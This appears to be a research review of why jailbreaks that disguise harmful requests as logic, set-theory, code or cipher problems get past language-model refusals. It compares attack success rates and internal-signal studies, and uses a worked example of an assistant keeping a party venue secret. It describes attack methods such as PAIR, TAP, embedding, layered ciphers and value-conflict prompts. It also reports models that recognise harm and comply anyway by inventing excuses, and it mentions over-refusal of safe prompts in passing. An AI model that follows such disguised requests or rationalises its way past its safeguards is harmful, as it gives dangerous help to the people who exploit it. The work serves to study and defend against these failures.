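Much of this testing used mathematics as the forbidden subject, but none of the eight jailbreaks disguised a request as a mathematical or logical problem, so the jailbreak tax for those attacks is unknown. It could be high, because PAIR and TAP also rewrite the prompt and caused some of the largest losses. The tax might be lower for embedding, which can leave the wording of the request intact. Ma and colleagues had the impression that reasoning models gave more specific and actionable answers once an attack succeeded, but they didn't measure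 this.

Researchers could use harmless facts to measure how much reformulation reduces a model's accuracy. They would tell a model to keep the facts secret, have a helper turn questions about them into set-theory or logic problems, and count how often the model gave the right fact. An answer key would also catch answers that had drifted from the original question, because they would be marked wrong.

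## Why a formal problem can escape refusal

The usual explanation for these jailbreaks is a short argument:

1. The model understands the formal problem well enough to solve it.
2. It refuses a request only if it recognises that the request is harmful.
3. The formal framing keeps it from recognising the harm, or gives it a reason to answer that outweighs the harm.
4. So it answers.

When a jailbreak of this kind succeeds, the model must have understood the problem well enough to solve it. An assistant that names the boathouse has worked out which place belongs to both of Dana's sets. But it could do that without understanding what the exercise was for, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it knew it was giving away a secret.

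The claim that refusal depends on recognising harm is weaker. Xue and colleagues found that training can make a model refuse in response to harmless phrases such as "can you help me", so a model may refuse without recognising any harm. Recognising harm doesn't guarantee refusal either, since R1 often mentions the risks of a request and then complies.

The argument has a gap because non-recognition and override aren't the only possible explanations. In non-recognition, the assistant sees only an exercise about sets. In override, it sees that the answer will reveal the venue but puts solving the exercise ahead of keeping the secret. It might also see the harm and answer because nothing in the exercise triggers a refusal, in which case there was no tendency to refuse that the exercise had to override.

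### Two failures of safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the two standard explanations for why safety training fails. In mismatched generalisation, the model learned in pre-training to handle a kind of input that its safety training never covered, so it can follow the request but its safeguards don't carry over. In competing objectives, a prompt puts the model's training to be safe in conflict with its training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly.

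"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tests two explanations for why safety training fails, using attacks based on each and 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the plain requests and to 34% of those written in Base64, a standard encoding that safety data probably doesn't contain. Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal raised the rate from 3% to 25%, while the opposite instructions produced no harmful answers. Combining several attacks of both kinds raised the rate to 94%, so one prompt can exploit both failures.

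Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe the confirmation of their theory as indirect. An attack inspired by a theory can succeed for a reason other than the one the theory gives.

Mismatched generalisation also differs slightly from a failure to recognise harm. A model could learn what is harmful in pre-training but learn when to refuse only in safety training. It might then recognise harm in a logical formula and still not refuse, because its safety training covered only requests written in ordinary sentences. Peng and colleagues attribute LogiBreak's success to mismatched generalisation, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of their reformulations to a failure to recognise intent, but neither group measured whether the models recognised the harm.

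### What each explanation predicts

Researchers could look for recognition in three places:

| Measurement | Non-recognition predicts | Override predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether the reformulated request could cause harm | It says yes no more often than for a harmless problem of the same form | It usually says yes |
| Measure its internal signal for harmfulness | About as low as for the harmless problem | About as high as for the plain harmful request |
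| Read its chain of thought | It treats the request as an exercise throughout | It mentions the harm, then continues |

The harmless problem is an essential control. For Dana's exercise, it could be the same question about a dinner that isn't a secret. If a model labels both exercises harmful, its label for Dana's doesn't show that it detected the secret party.

These measurements do not distinguish override from a refusal that never started, because the model detects the harm in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to keep the form of the problem and reduce the pressure to solve it, for instance by telling the model that an unfinished answer is fine. If override is the cause, refusals should then become more common.

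### Asking the model to classify the request

Claude Sonnet 4 usually recognised the danger in the logical formulas that Atil and colleagues sent it, but it was also the model that resisted the attack. This leaves open whether models that comply would recognise the harm if asked.

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still carry it out. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models that further training had made compliant. Those trained by reinforcement learning carried out harmful requests, but when asked about the same requests, they rated them as breaking policy and deserving refusal about as strongly as the original models did. Those trained by imitating examples largely lost that ability. Retraining a model is a much bigger change than rewording a prompt, however, so the same may not hold for reworded prompts.

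*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens. In the harmful tasks, the harm became clear only when the agents combined facts from different screens. Agents working without written reasoning said they should stop on 62% to 73% of these tasks, but also on 38% to 44% of matched harmless ones. Testing only the harmful tasks would have made their judgement look much better.

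The timing of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked just as the agent was about to confirm a harmful action, it said to stop 29% to 45% of the time if the crucial fact was on the current screen, but only 2% to 14% of the time if the fact had appeared several screens earlier. A model may recognise harm when asked about it but not while it is working. Asking about a reformulated request afterwards would show that the model can recognise the harm, but not that it did so while answering, which override requires.

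### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Researchers can avoid asking by measuring the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes at each point in the text. They average the states for two groups of requests and subtract:

direction = (average state for harmful requests) − (average state for harmless requests)

The further a new request's state lies along this direction, the more the model seems to treat it as harmful. Comparing requests the model refuses with those it answers gives a refusal direction in the same way.

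Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ. At the end of the user's request, the model's internal states grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that introduce the model's turn, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. For some harmless requests that the model refused, the states at the earlier point still grouped with those of other harmless requests.

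To check what the directions meant, the researchers altered the model's internal state before it answered whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". A reader of their post on the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that saying "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction might mainly produce the words of a refusal.

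Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. When used as a detector on one Qwen model, the harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The model evidently had information about harm that it didn't act on, which counts against the explanation that it failed to recognize those prompts as harmful. But persuasion, unlike Dana's exercise, leaves the request readable.

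The type of disguise matters, according to Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*. On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared three kinds of successful jailbreak before the model had written anything:

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to adopt a persona | High | Low |
| Rewording the request with PAIR | Low | High |
| Disguising the request as code | Low | Low |

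Of the three attacks, disguising a request as code is the most similar to restating it as mathematics, and its result is what we would expect if the model doesn't recognize the request as harmful. With PAIR, oddly, the model complied even though its refusal signal was high, so a high signal doesn't guarantee refusal.

Harm recognition returned once the model started to answer. Over the first 32 tokens of the response, both signals rose strongly for the persona and PAIR, and moderately for code. Chua and colleagues think this happens too late to change what the model does. If mathematical problems work the same way, a failure to recognize harm could explain why the assistant starts on Dana's exercise, but not why it goes on to write "the boathouse".

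However, the "harmfulness" signal may partly reflect dangerous topics rather than harm. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from a collection of ordinary conversations, so the two groups differed in subject as well as harm.

### Where the signal gets lost

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, dealt with this by writing a harmless counterpart to each harmful request on the same topic and in the same form. They measured the difference between the two inside the model, first in plain form (r) and then inside a role play (δ). Their score is how much of the original difference survives:

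score = (δ · r) ÷ |r|²

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong in the original direction as before, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. If r is (4, 0) and δ is (1, 3), the score is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25. The role-play difference is still fairly large, but most of it is now in a different direction.

When role play bypassed refusal, the score stayed high at the request but fell at the start of the answer. The model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had less influence on its reply. This held across three model families. The researchers then added the missing difference back at the start of the answer, and refusals returned. This is causal evidence, which most of the other studies lack, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model failed to recognize the harm. It doesn't establish that another goal outweighed refusal, since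 a signal can weaken without a competing goal.

A single direction is unlikely to explain refusal in every model. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that removing the refusal direction made three models refuse less, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. In four of the five models, the refusal signal also fell when the model could use tools. Changing the kind of task can therefore weaken refusal, at least as measured by this signal.

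### Attention to harmful words

A language model assigns weights, called attention, to the earlier words it draws on as it writes each new one. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, measured the share that goes to harmful words:

attention share = (attention on harmful words) ÷ (attention on all words)

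They calculated it separately for the prompt and the chain of thought in 100 jailbreak attempts on Qwen3-8B, 42 of which succeeded. Successful attempts tended to have a lower share in the prompt and a higher share in the chain of thought than failed ones. One failed attempt had 4.3% in the prompt and 0.7% in the chain of thought, while one successful attempt had 2.7% and 6.8%.

Lin and colleagues suggest that low attention to harmful words in the prompt weakens the safeguards that detect malicious intent. That would support the view that the model fails to recognize the request as harmful, but a longer disguise lowers the share of attention on harmful words even if the model detects all of them. If a model spread its attention evenly, four harmful words would get 4% of it in a 100-word prompt and 2% in a 200-word prompt.

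The researchers also measured attention while the model was writing its output. A refusal often refers to what the user asked for, which would raise the prompt's share of attention. A chain of thought that works through a harmful task contains more harmful words. The attention pattern may therefore be a result of complying or refusing. To test whether it is a cause, researchers could change the attention and see whether the model's decision changes.

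### What the chain of thought reveals

A model's chain of thought sometimes appears to recognize that a request is harmful and continue anyway. Ma and colleagues describe one such case, in which Grok 3 was working on an embedded request. Its chain of thought described a condition in the question as sounding dangerous and illegal, but continued "for the sake of this exercise" and produced the harmful content on the way to a numerical answer. A failure to recognize the harm can't explain this response. However, this is a single case, and embedding had left the dangerous wording visible.

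*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for labelling harmful behaviour in reasoning, distinguishes a model that uses a charitable view of the user to justify complying from one that weighs competing principles and might still refuse. If the family's assistant writes "Dana probably just wants to practise sets", it may be making an excuse or an honest mistake, so passages like this need careful reading.

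Reasoning that doesn't mention harm is even harder to interpret because, as the *SEAM* researchers warn, written reasoning need not reflect what drives the model's behaviour. But it can still affect the answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four reasoning models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains, so the models hadn't always decided whether to refuse before they started reasoning.

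On some prompts, changing the first sentence of the model's reasoning was enough to change whether it complied. The researchers gave a distilled R1 model different opening sentences for its reasoning about one harmful request and sampled fifteen continuations of each. The average StrongREJECT score was 0.98 after an opening about figuring out the answer and 0.00 after one about someone asking for the information. For the family's assistant, the corresponding openings would be "I need to work out where the party is" and "Dana is asking me where the party is".

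This is the most direct evidence here that starting to solve a problem can itself prevent a refusal, but it is limited. The researchers picked prompts on which the model was inconsistent, the request was in plain words, and another opening about figuring something out averaged only 0.18. The refusals of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B formed more gradually over the chain of thought.

### Setting a model's objectives against each other

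If override is right, giving a model a stronger reason to answer should make it comply more often, even when the harmful request stays readable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks*, tested this in April 2026 with more than 1,300 harmful prompts from five collections. They added either conflicts between values a model is supposed to have, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or dilemmas in which refusing also seems to cause harm. Llama Guard 3 was the judge. These are the success rates for QwQ-32B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron:

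| Requests | QwQ: plain | QwQ: value conflicts | QwQ: dilemmas | Nemotron: plain | Nemotron: value conflicts | Nemotron: dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 4.0% | 49.2% | 41.7% | 37.5% | 44.2% | 50.5% |
| HarmBench | 23.5% | 42.0% | 36.5% | 54.5% | 59.0% | 67.0% |
| HarmfulQ | 1.5% | 33.0% | 39.5% | 2.5% | 6.5% | 20.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 13.0% | 41.0% | 42.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 54.0% |
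| StrongREJECT | 6.0% | 30.5% | 44.0% | 39.6% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

The effect was large on QwQ and modest on Nemotron, which already answered many plain requests. The researchers tested R1 on only 50 HarmfulQ prompts, and the rate rose from 0% to 12% with value conflicts and to 18% with dilemmas.

The conflict prompts also imposed a particular format, so Liu and colleagues tested QwQ with the format alone. Success rates were between 1.5% and 19%, close to those for plain requests, so the format explains little of the increase.

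But the value-conflict prompts also included an instruction to favour one side, such as helpfulness. Removing the conflict removed that instruction too, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of the instruction. A further control could keep the same conflict but instruct the model to favour harmlessness.

Liu and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that adding a conflict hardly changed the early layers but changed the middle and late layers more. In one late layer of QwQ, the activity of neurons they labelled safety-related largely overlapped with the model's general activity. They interpret this as interference with the safeguards. However, they had selected neurons that were influential when an attack succeeded, which doesn't establish that the neurons' function is safety. They also didn't undo the overlap to see whether refusals returned,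 as Chowdhury and colleagues did with role play.

Three models with extra safety training had average attack success rates of 3% or less under the same prompts, so competing objectives don't make failure inevitable. The study supports the general idea that another objective can override refusal. But none of the conflicts it tested was between refusing and solving a mathematical problem, so it doesn't show that a set-theory exercise works this way.

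### Is there a drive to solve problems?

Models tend to finish the problems they are given, and training on mathematics and code rewards correct answers, although some reasoning models also get safety training that can reward refusals. The common claim that a model's drive to solve problems overrides its policy is therefore a reasonable description of behaviour. To explain why models comply, researchers would also need to identify something inside the model that pushes towards a solution and weakens refusal, and measure it separately from compliance. The payoff formula for Dana's quiz doesn't provide such evidence, because it can fit any rate of compliance.

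The most relevant attempt to find such a mechanism concerns code. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecCloak*, rewrote 104 requests for harmful programs as engineering specifications and tested five open models. The refusal rates were:

| Version of the request | Alarming words kept | Alarming words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 74% to 100% | 38% to 66% |
| Specification | 0% to 9% | 0% to 7% |

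Hiding the alarming words had some effect, but presenting the request as a specification had a much larger effect, even when the words remained. A failure to detect those words does not easily explain this result on its own. The result fits the idea that a technical task puts a model in a different mode.

Chen and colleagues looked for that mode by using harmless programming tasks to find an internal direction that separates producing code from explaining or reviewing it. The specifications moved all five models towards producing code, but so did a harmless request in ordinary prose for code without explanation. The shift may therefore only reflect the kind of output the user wants, and the researchers call its causal role "unestablished".

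Adding the average difference between the specifications and the plain requests to the models' internal states also changed every refusal tested into another response. On Qwen3-8B, though, a random change of the same size also removed 42 of 63 refusals and garbled more than half of the model's outputs. Disrupting a model can therefore stop it from refusing without revealing why it refused.

There is causal evidence that, in role play, a signal about harm loses its influence before the answer begins, and that the opening of the reasoning matters for some plain requests. For requests rewritten in set theory or formal logic, "drive to solve problems" still only describes behaviour.

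### Three hard cases

An epidemiology student gives a language model equations for the spread of a disease and asks what share of the population must be immune to stop an outbreak. In the simplest epidemic model, the answer is 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. If R is 3, the answer is two thirds. The language model should answer this question, so doing so is not a sign that it failed to recognize harm or recognized it and answered anyway. If its chain of thought mentions dangerous diseases and then concludes that the question is educational, that conclusion is correct, even though it might look like an excuse.

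Internal signals could also mislead a researcher in this case. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that detectors trained on such signals flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. A more basic difficulty is that similar equations could describe an outbreak someone wants to stop and one someone wants to cause. If the problem doesn't state the user's purpose, the model can't detect it there.

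Suppose a model is given a detective puzzle in which four guests had access to different cups at different times, and it must work out who poisoned the host. The answer is a name, which doesn't teach anyone how to poison someone, so a model that refuses has probably reacted to the word "poison". If solving the puzzle required explaining how to prepare the poison, the same story would be an embedding attack. Both versions describe an equally serious crime, so the model has to consider what a solution would contain.

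The last case is a formal problem that the model can't parse. When Wei and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 Turbo requests in Base64, 91% of its responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers, because it couldn't follow the encoding. It gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests, compared with GPT-4's 34%, but the lower rate wasn't due to better safeguards. Its harmfulness signal might well have been low for the same reason. If a model can't solve the problem, a low signal isn't evidence of non-recognition.

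A harmless answer does not always mean that the model misunderstood, either. *BreakFun* (2025), a study of requests disguised as structured data, counts it as an indirect refusal when a model fills the structure with something innocent, such as instructions for baking a cake. If the assistant answered Dana's exercise with "the Rose Hotel", it might have made a mistake about the sets or recognised what she was asking.

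## Does reasoning training make models more vulnerable?

HauntAttack found a correlation between mathematical ability and vulnerability, but it has too many other possible explanations to settle whether reasoning training makes models more vulnerable. That question also combines three separate claims. Suppose Dana's family replaces its assistant with a version given extra training in mathematics.

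- The new assistant may name the boathouse when Dana asks outright where her party is. The training has then weakened its refusals, and she doesn't need an exercise.
- It may refuse the plain question as before, but solve an exercise about sets that the old assistant got wrong. The training has then made it better at following problems.
- It may give a different answer when it thinks for longer before replying, with no change in its training at all.

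These effects can work against each other, because for a reformulated request

attack success rate = (share of problems the model follows) × (share of those it answers harmfully)

Suppose the old assistant understands 40% of Dana's exercises and gives away the secret in half of those, or 20% of all the exercises. The new one understands 80% and gives away the secret in 40% of those, or 32% of the total. The new assistant gives away the secret more often overall, even though it is less likely to do so in an exercise it understands.

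### Self-jailbreaking

The best evidence that reasoning training weakens refusal comes from *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Yong and Bach sent StrongREJECT's requests, in plain words, to nine reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and to the models they were made from. The attack success rate was under 5% for the original models and 60% to 95% for the reasoning models.

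The models were trained on harmless mathematics, code and science problems, and the s1.1 models saw only 1,000 of these. Some developers trained their models to imitate worked examples, some used reinforcement learning and some did both, so the vulnerability doesn't seem to be specific to one method.

In self-jailbreaking, a reasoning model generates its own justification for answering a plainly worded harmful request. Typically, it writes that the request is illegal, then that the user might be a security professional, a novelist or a student, although nothing in the prompt suggests this. For example, the family's assistant might write that the venue is meant to be a secret, then that Dana is perhaps helping with the decorations, and then name the boathouse. Yong and Bach did not find phrases typical of this reasoning, such as "maybe the user", in the public training data for s1.1, so the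 model probably didn't copy the pattern from that data.

Excuses of this kind appeared in only 20% to 60% of the successes, depending on the model. GPT-5 labelled the excuses, and its labels agreed well with people's on 250 chains of thought (93.9% precision and 93.0% recall), so missed excuses are unlikely to account for the rest. The models therefore often complied without such an excuse, and Yong and Bach accept that other mechanisms must be involved.

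The researchers counted an answer as a success if the judge scored it above 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the success rates include answers that were mostly unhelpful but contained one useful detail. They also limited the models' thinking to 500 tokens, or a few hundred words, though they allowed 8,000 when testing mathematics. Longer reasoning might have led a model to refuse or to produce more justifications for complying, so the rates in ordinary use could be lower or higher.

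Fine-tuning itself, rather than learning to reason, may explain some of the rise. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning an ordinary model on harmless data can weaken its refusals even when the data has nothing to do with reasoning. Yong and Bach argue that their models failed differently, because the models could still identify the requests as harmful. But the study has no comparison group trained on the same problems with short answers and no reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the reasoning in the 1,000 worked solutions.

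There is fairly good evidence that the models could still recognize harmful requests. When asked whether each request was safe or unsafe, three of the reasoning models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. However, all of the requests were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The chains of thought are stronger evidence, because in more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases they correctly identified the request as harmful.

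*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. When Qwen3-32B gave an unsafe answer, its reasoning had identified the risk nearly 80% of the time, and for R1 the figure was 93.7%. These shares are much higher than Yong and Bach's 20% to 60%, partly because Mao and colleagues use a different definition, which includes cases where the model's reasoning concludes that a warning is enough and the model answers anyway. Those cases made up more than 55% of the total for every model, and cases where the model reinterpreted the user's intent as innocent made up about 40%.

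In the remaining 2% to 5%, complicated or contradictory logic in the prompt confused the model. This seems closest to the effect a formal problem might have, but we can infer little about formal problems from the low figure because the WildJailbreak prompts were not written as mathematics.

### What changes inside the model

Yong and Bach also tried to measure what the excuses do. They built two directions in the model's internal state, much as Zhao and colleagues had for harmfulness and refusal. For compliance, they gave a model 100 safety-related questions with instructions either to help with everything or to refuse everything. For perceived harmfulness, the instructions were to classify every prompt as unsafe or every prompt as safe. They then scored the state at each layer:

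projection score = (h · v) ÷ |V|

Here h is the model's state at that layer, v is the direction at that layer, and V joins the directions for all the layers into one vector. A positive score means the state points towards compliance, or towards detecting harm.

Before any thinking, s1.1-7B had a much higher compliance score than the Qwen model it was trained from. The reasoning training had therefore made the model more ready to comply even before it wrote any excuses, which fits with the finding that many successful jailbreaks contained no excuses.

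The counterfactual test dealt with the excuses themselves. Whenever GPT-5 flagged a sentence in the chain of thought as self-jailbreaking, the researchers went back and had the model rewrite that one sentence until it was no longer an excuse. Everything before it stayed the same. Over 102 cases, the average changes were:

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
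| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten | −0.2 | +0.1 |

So the excuse itself moves both signals. This is not very surprising, because a sentence suggesting that the request is for a story should lower a measure of how harmful the request seems. It matters more whether the signals affect the answer. When Yong and Bach pushed the model's state back towards perceived harmfulness just after the excuse, the model began refusing again, and it refused more often the harder they pushed. They tested only harmful requests, so the same push might also make the model refuse harmless ones.

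The level of the harmfulness score depends on which text the researchers used to build the direction, as they report in an appendix. Before thinking, both models seemed to represent the StrongREJECT requests as safe when the direction came from the model's responses, but as very unsafe when it came from the prompts. The score fell after an excuse in both cases, so the change in the score is more trustworthy than its level.

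If that reading is right, the assistant's reasoning in self-jailbreaking leads it to conclude that the secret hardly matters, which is not quite override. In the earlier payoff formula, with β at 1, a safety loss of 3 and a weighted gain of 2 from being helpful, the assistant names the boathouse 27% of the time. If it concludes that Dana is probably helping with the decorations and the loss falls to 1, the rate rises to 73%, with the gain unchanged.

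### Fifty safety examples

Restoring the refusals took very little data. Yong and Bach retrained the Qwen model on the same 1,000 problems plus 50 examples of reasoning about a safety policy and then refusing, drawn from a public set called STAR-1. They did the same with a Llama model. The attack success rates were:

| Requests | Qwen, reasoning only | Qwen, with 50 examples | Llama, reasoning only | Llama, with 50 examples |
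|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain StrongREJECT | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| StrongREJECT, past-tense jailbreak | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The Qwen model kept its scores on mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning. In these responses, the model suggested an innocent purpose for the request but refused anyway, so an excuse doesn't always lead to a harmful answer.

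Reasoning training therefore doesn't have to weaken a model's refusals, and the large increases in vulnerability seem to come mostly from leaving safety out of the training. Mao and colleagues reached a similar result by rewriting only the part of the reasoning that justified complying with the harmful request. This cut the average attack success rate against Qwen3-32B on five safety tests from 39.8% to 6.1%, while the model's AIME score stayed at about 82%.

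However, Yong and Bach didn't report how many harmless requests their repaired models refused. The models' mathematics scores can't rule out excessive refusals, because one of the RealSafe models kept its mathematical ability while refusing almost nine in ten safe prompts. The repair also works less well against disguised requests. WildJailbreak prompts still succeeded three to four times as often as plain requests, and they succeeded 21.4% of the time against a comparison model trained on all of STAR-1, which suggests that plain examples alone won't cover reworded requests.

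These tests show that reasoning training can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests written in plain language. None of the tests used a formal reformulation, so they don't show how the training affects a model's response to one like Dana's exercise.

### Reasoning models and their counterparts

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, using 35 sets of attack prompts. The reasoning models were slightly safer, with an average success rate of 42.5% against 45.5%. The average covers some large differences in both directions:

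| Attack | Sets of prompts | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| "Do Anything Now" role play | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Malicious web scripts | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

The overall result depends on how the seven categories are weighted. If each counts equally, the order reverses, with 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the non-reasoning models. The three-point overall difference is therefore weak evidence either way.

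The two categories in which reasoning models did worst each rest on a single set of prompts, and the results differ between model families. TAP's success rate rose from 3.7% on DeepSeek-V3 to 81.5% on R1, and from 40.7% to 81.5% in the Qwen pair, but fell from 48.1% to 25.9% in the Llama pair. These percentages are all multiples of 1/27, so they probably come from 27 responses per model. The rise in the DeepSeek pair is far too large to be chance, but it may be specific to those prompts.

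The two models in each pair also differ in more than reasoning. The ordinary Qwen model specialises in code, while its partner, QwQ, is a general reasoning model. The ordinary Llama has 70 billion parameters, and its partner is Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter version. The DeepSeek pair is the closest match, but R1 had its own safety training.

That safety training may be why Krishna and colleagues found no jump like the one Yong and Bach found, from under 5% to over 60%. Another reason is that the attacks Krishna and colleagues used already worked on ordinary models nearly half the time, which left less room for a rise. Their test doesn't directly measure vulnerability to formal problems, because none of the seven categories recasts a request as mathematics or logic. Some, like the terminal control codes, are closer to computer security than to jailbreaking.

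### Teaching a model to reason about policy

The case that reasoning makes models safer begins with OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how the company trained o1 and its relatives to think about written policy before answering. The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant policy text in front of the model along with a prompt, and collects chains of thought that refer to the policy. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters out the poor ones.
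3. It removes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what is left, so that the model has to recall the policy for itself.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model that can see the policy scores the answers.

Unlike ordinary refusal training, this method teaches the model the written rule as well as how to apply it. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted StrongREJECT's jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also did well at answering XSTest's safe prompts. The models differed in too many ways to credit the method with the whole improvement, but the result is evidence against the view that reasoning generally makes models less safe.

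OpenAI gave an example of o1 handling an encoded request but no success rate for such requests. The request was written in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and came with instructions meant to keep o1 from refusing. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, and went through the policy before refusing.

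This method is well suited to ciphers, because once the model has decoded the request, it can check it as if the user had written it plainly. But to refuse Dana's exercise, the assistant must work out what the answer would reveal to the person asking, and nothing in the text prompts it to. RACE's 82% success rate on o1, though from only fifty requests, also suggests that learning to reason about policy doesn't reliably stop a request presented as a series of reasoning tasks.

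The method may also transfer imperfectly between models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that models taught it by larger models can keep unsafe behaviour from their own base model.

### Thinking for longer

Other work keeps the training fixed and varies how long the model thinks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it answer 42 or add one to the correct result. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model thought for longer, without any training against the attacks.

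For requests for harmful information, however, the attacker was a language model that could rephrase the request, and its success rate didn't reliably fall when the target model reasoned for longer. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because content policies are ambiguous. The attacker often found a wording that the model could answer without clearly breaking a rule, and more reasoning doesn't help when the rule is unclear.

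Dana's exercise lies between these cases. The family's rule is clear, but whether it covers the exercise is not. Extra thinking could help, because once the assistant has reached the boathouse, it could notice that this is the name it was told to keep back. It could equally spend the extra time checking its sets. We can't tell which from the study, because its StrongREJECT score averages different kinds of attack and there is no separate result for encoded requests.

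Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer thinking also helps open models such as R1 and Qwen3, unless an attacker can access the reasoning. In that case, longer reasoning makes the model consistently less secure. This matters particularly for embedding, where the harmful content tends to appear in the reasoning. Suppose each paragraph of the assistant's reasoning has a 2% chance of mentioning the boathouse. The chance of a leak is about 10% over five paragraphs and about 64% over fifty, even if the final answer never names the place.

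*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra thinking adds more robustness the closer the parts of an attacked input are to the model's training data. Models that are already robust should therefore gain the most, and the paper's experiments supported this. For formal problems, the hypothesis implies that longer thinking should do little for a model that hasn't trained on harmful requests in logical form, and more for one that has. Nobody appears to have tested this for set theory or logic.

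The benefits are less clear when researchers turn thinking on and off. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a switch for this, so the same weights can answer with or without a chain of thought. Yang (2025), in *The Cost of Thinking*, ran four existing jailbreaks on four of them. These are the average success rates on AdvBench, worked out from the individual results:

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
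|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| 1.7B | 46.0% | 49.9% |
| 4B | 12.7% | 20.6% |
| 8B | 6.1% | 13.7% |

Thinking made every model more vulnerable on average, but vulnerability varied far more between model sizes. Across AdvBench and HarmBench, thinking raised the attack success rate in 29 of 32 comparisons, left one unchanged and lowered two. Results for one attack, AutoDAN, match to within 0.1 points on the two benchmarks, which is unlikely for different sets of requests, so there may be only about 28 independent comparisons.

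The Qwen3 experiments compared no thinking with some, while the o1 experiments compared some with more, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The Qwen3 models may also have learned to use their thinking differently. OpenAI had trained o1 to consult policy in its chain of thought, whereas Yang found that the Qwen3 models often used theirs to decide that a request was educational. When Yang steered the start of the thinking towards checking for safety, AutoDAN's success rate on the 8B model fell from 40.2% to zero, which suggests that what a model thinks about matters at least as much as whether it thinks.

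Reasoning effort has no simple effect on vulnerability, even within one model. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) studies an attack that exploits very long reasoning. It found GPT-5 mini most vulnerable at its low-effort setting, but concluded that raising the effort doesn't reliably make the model safer.

### Being able to follow the disguise

None of those on-and-off tests used requests that were hard to read. The closest test that did is from Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025). In *Three Minds, One Legend*, they encoded harmful requests in one to six layers of cipher and sent them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. They measured how often Claude recovered the original text and how often the attack succeeded.

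Recovery fell steadily as the number of layers increased, while the attack's success rate rose to a peak and then fell. With Claude's thinking off, the peak came at two layers. Turning thinking on moved the peak to three layers and raised it to over 65%. The attack always did better with thinking on when it used two or more layers, but thinking may have helped Claude resist when there was only one.

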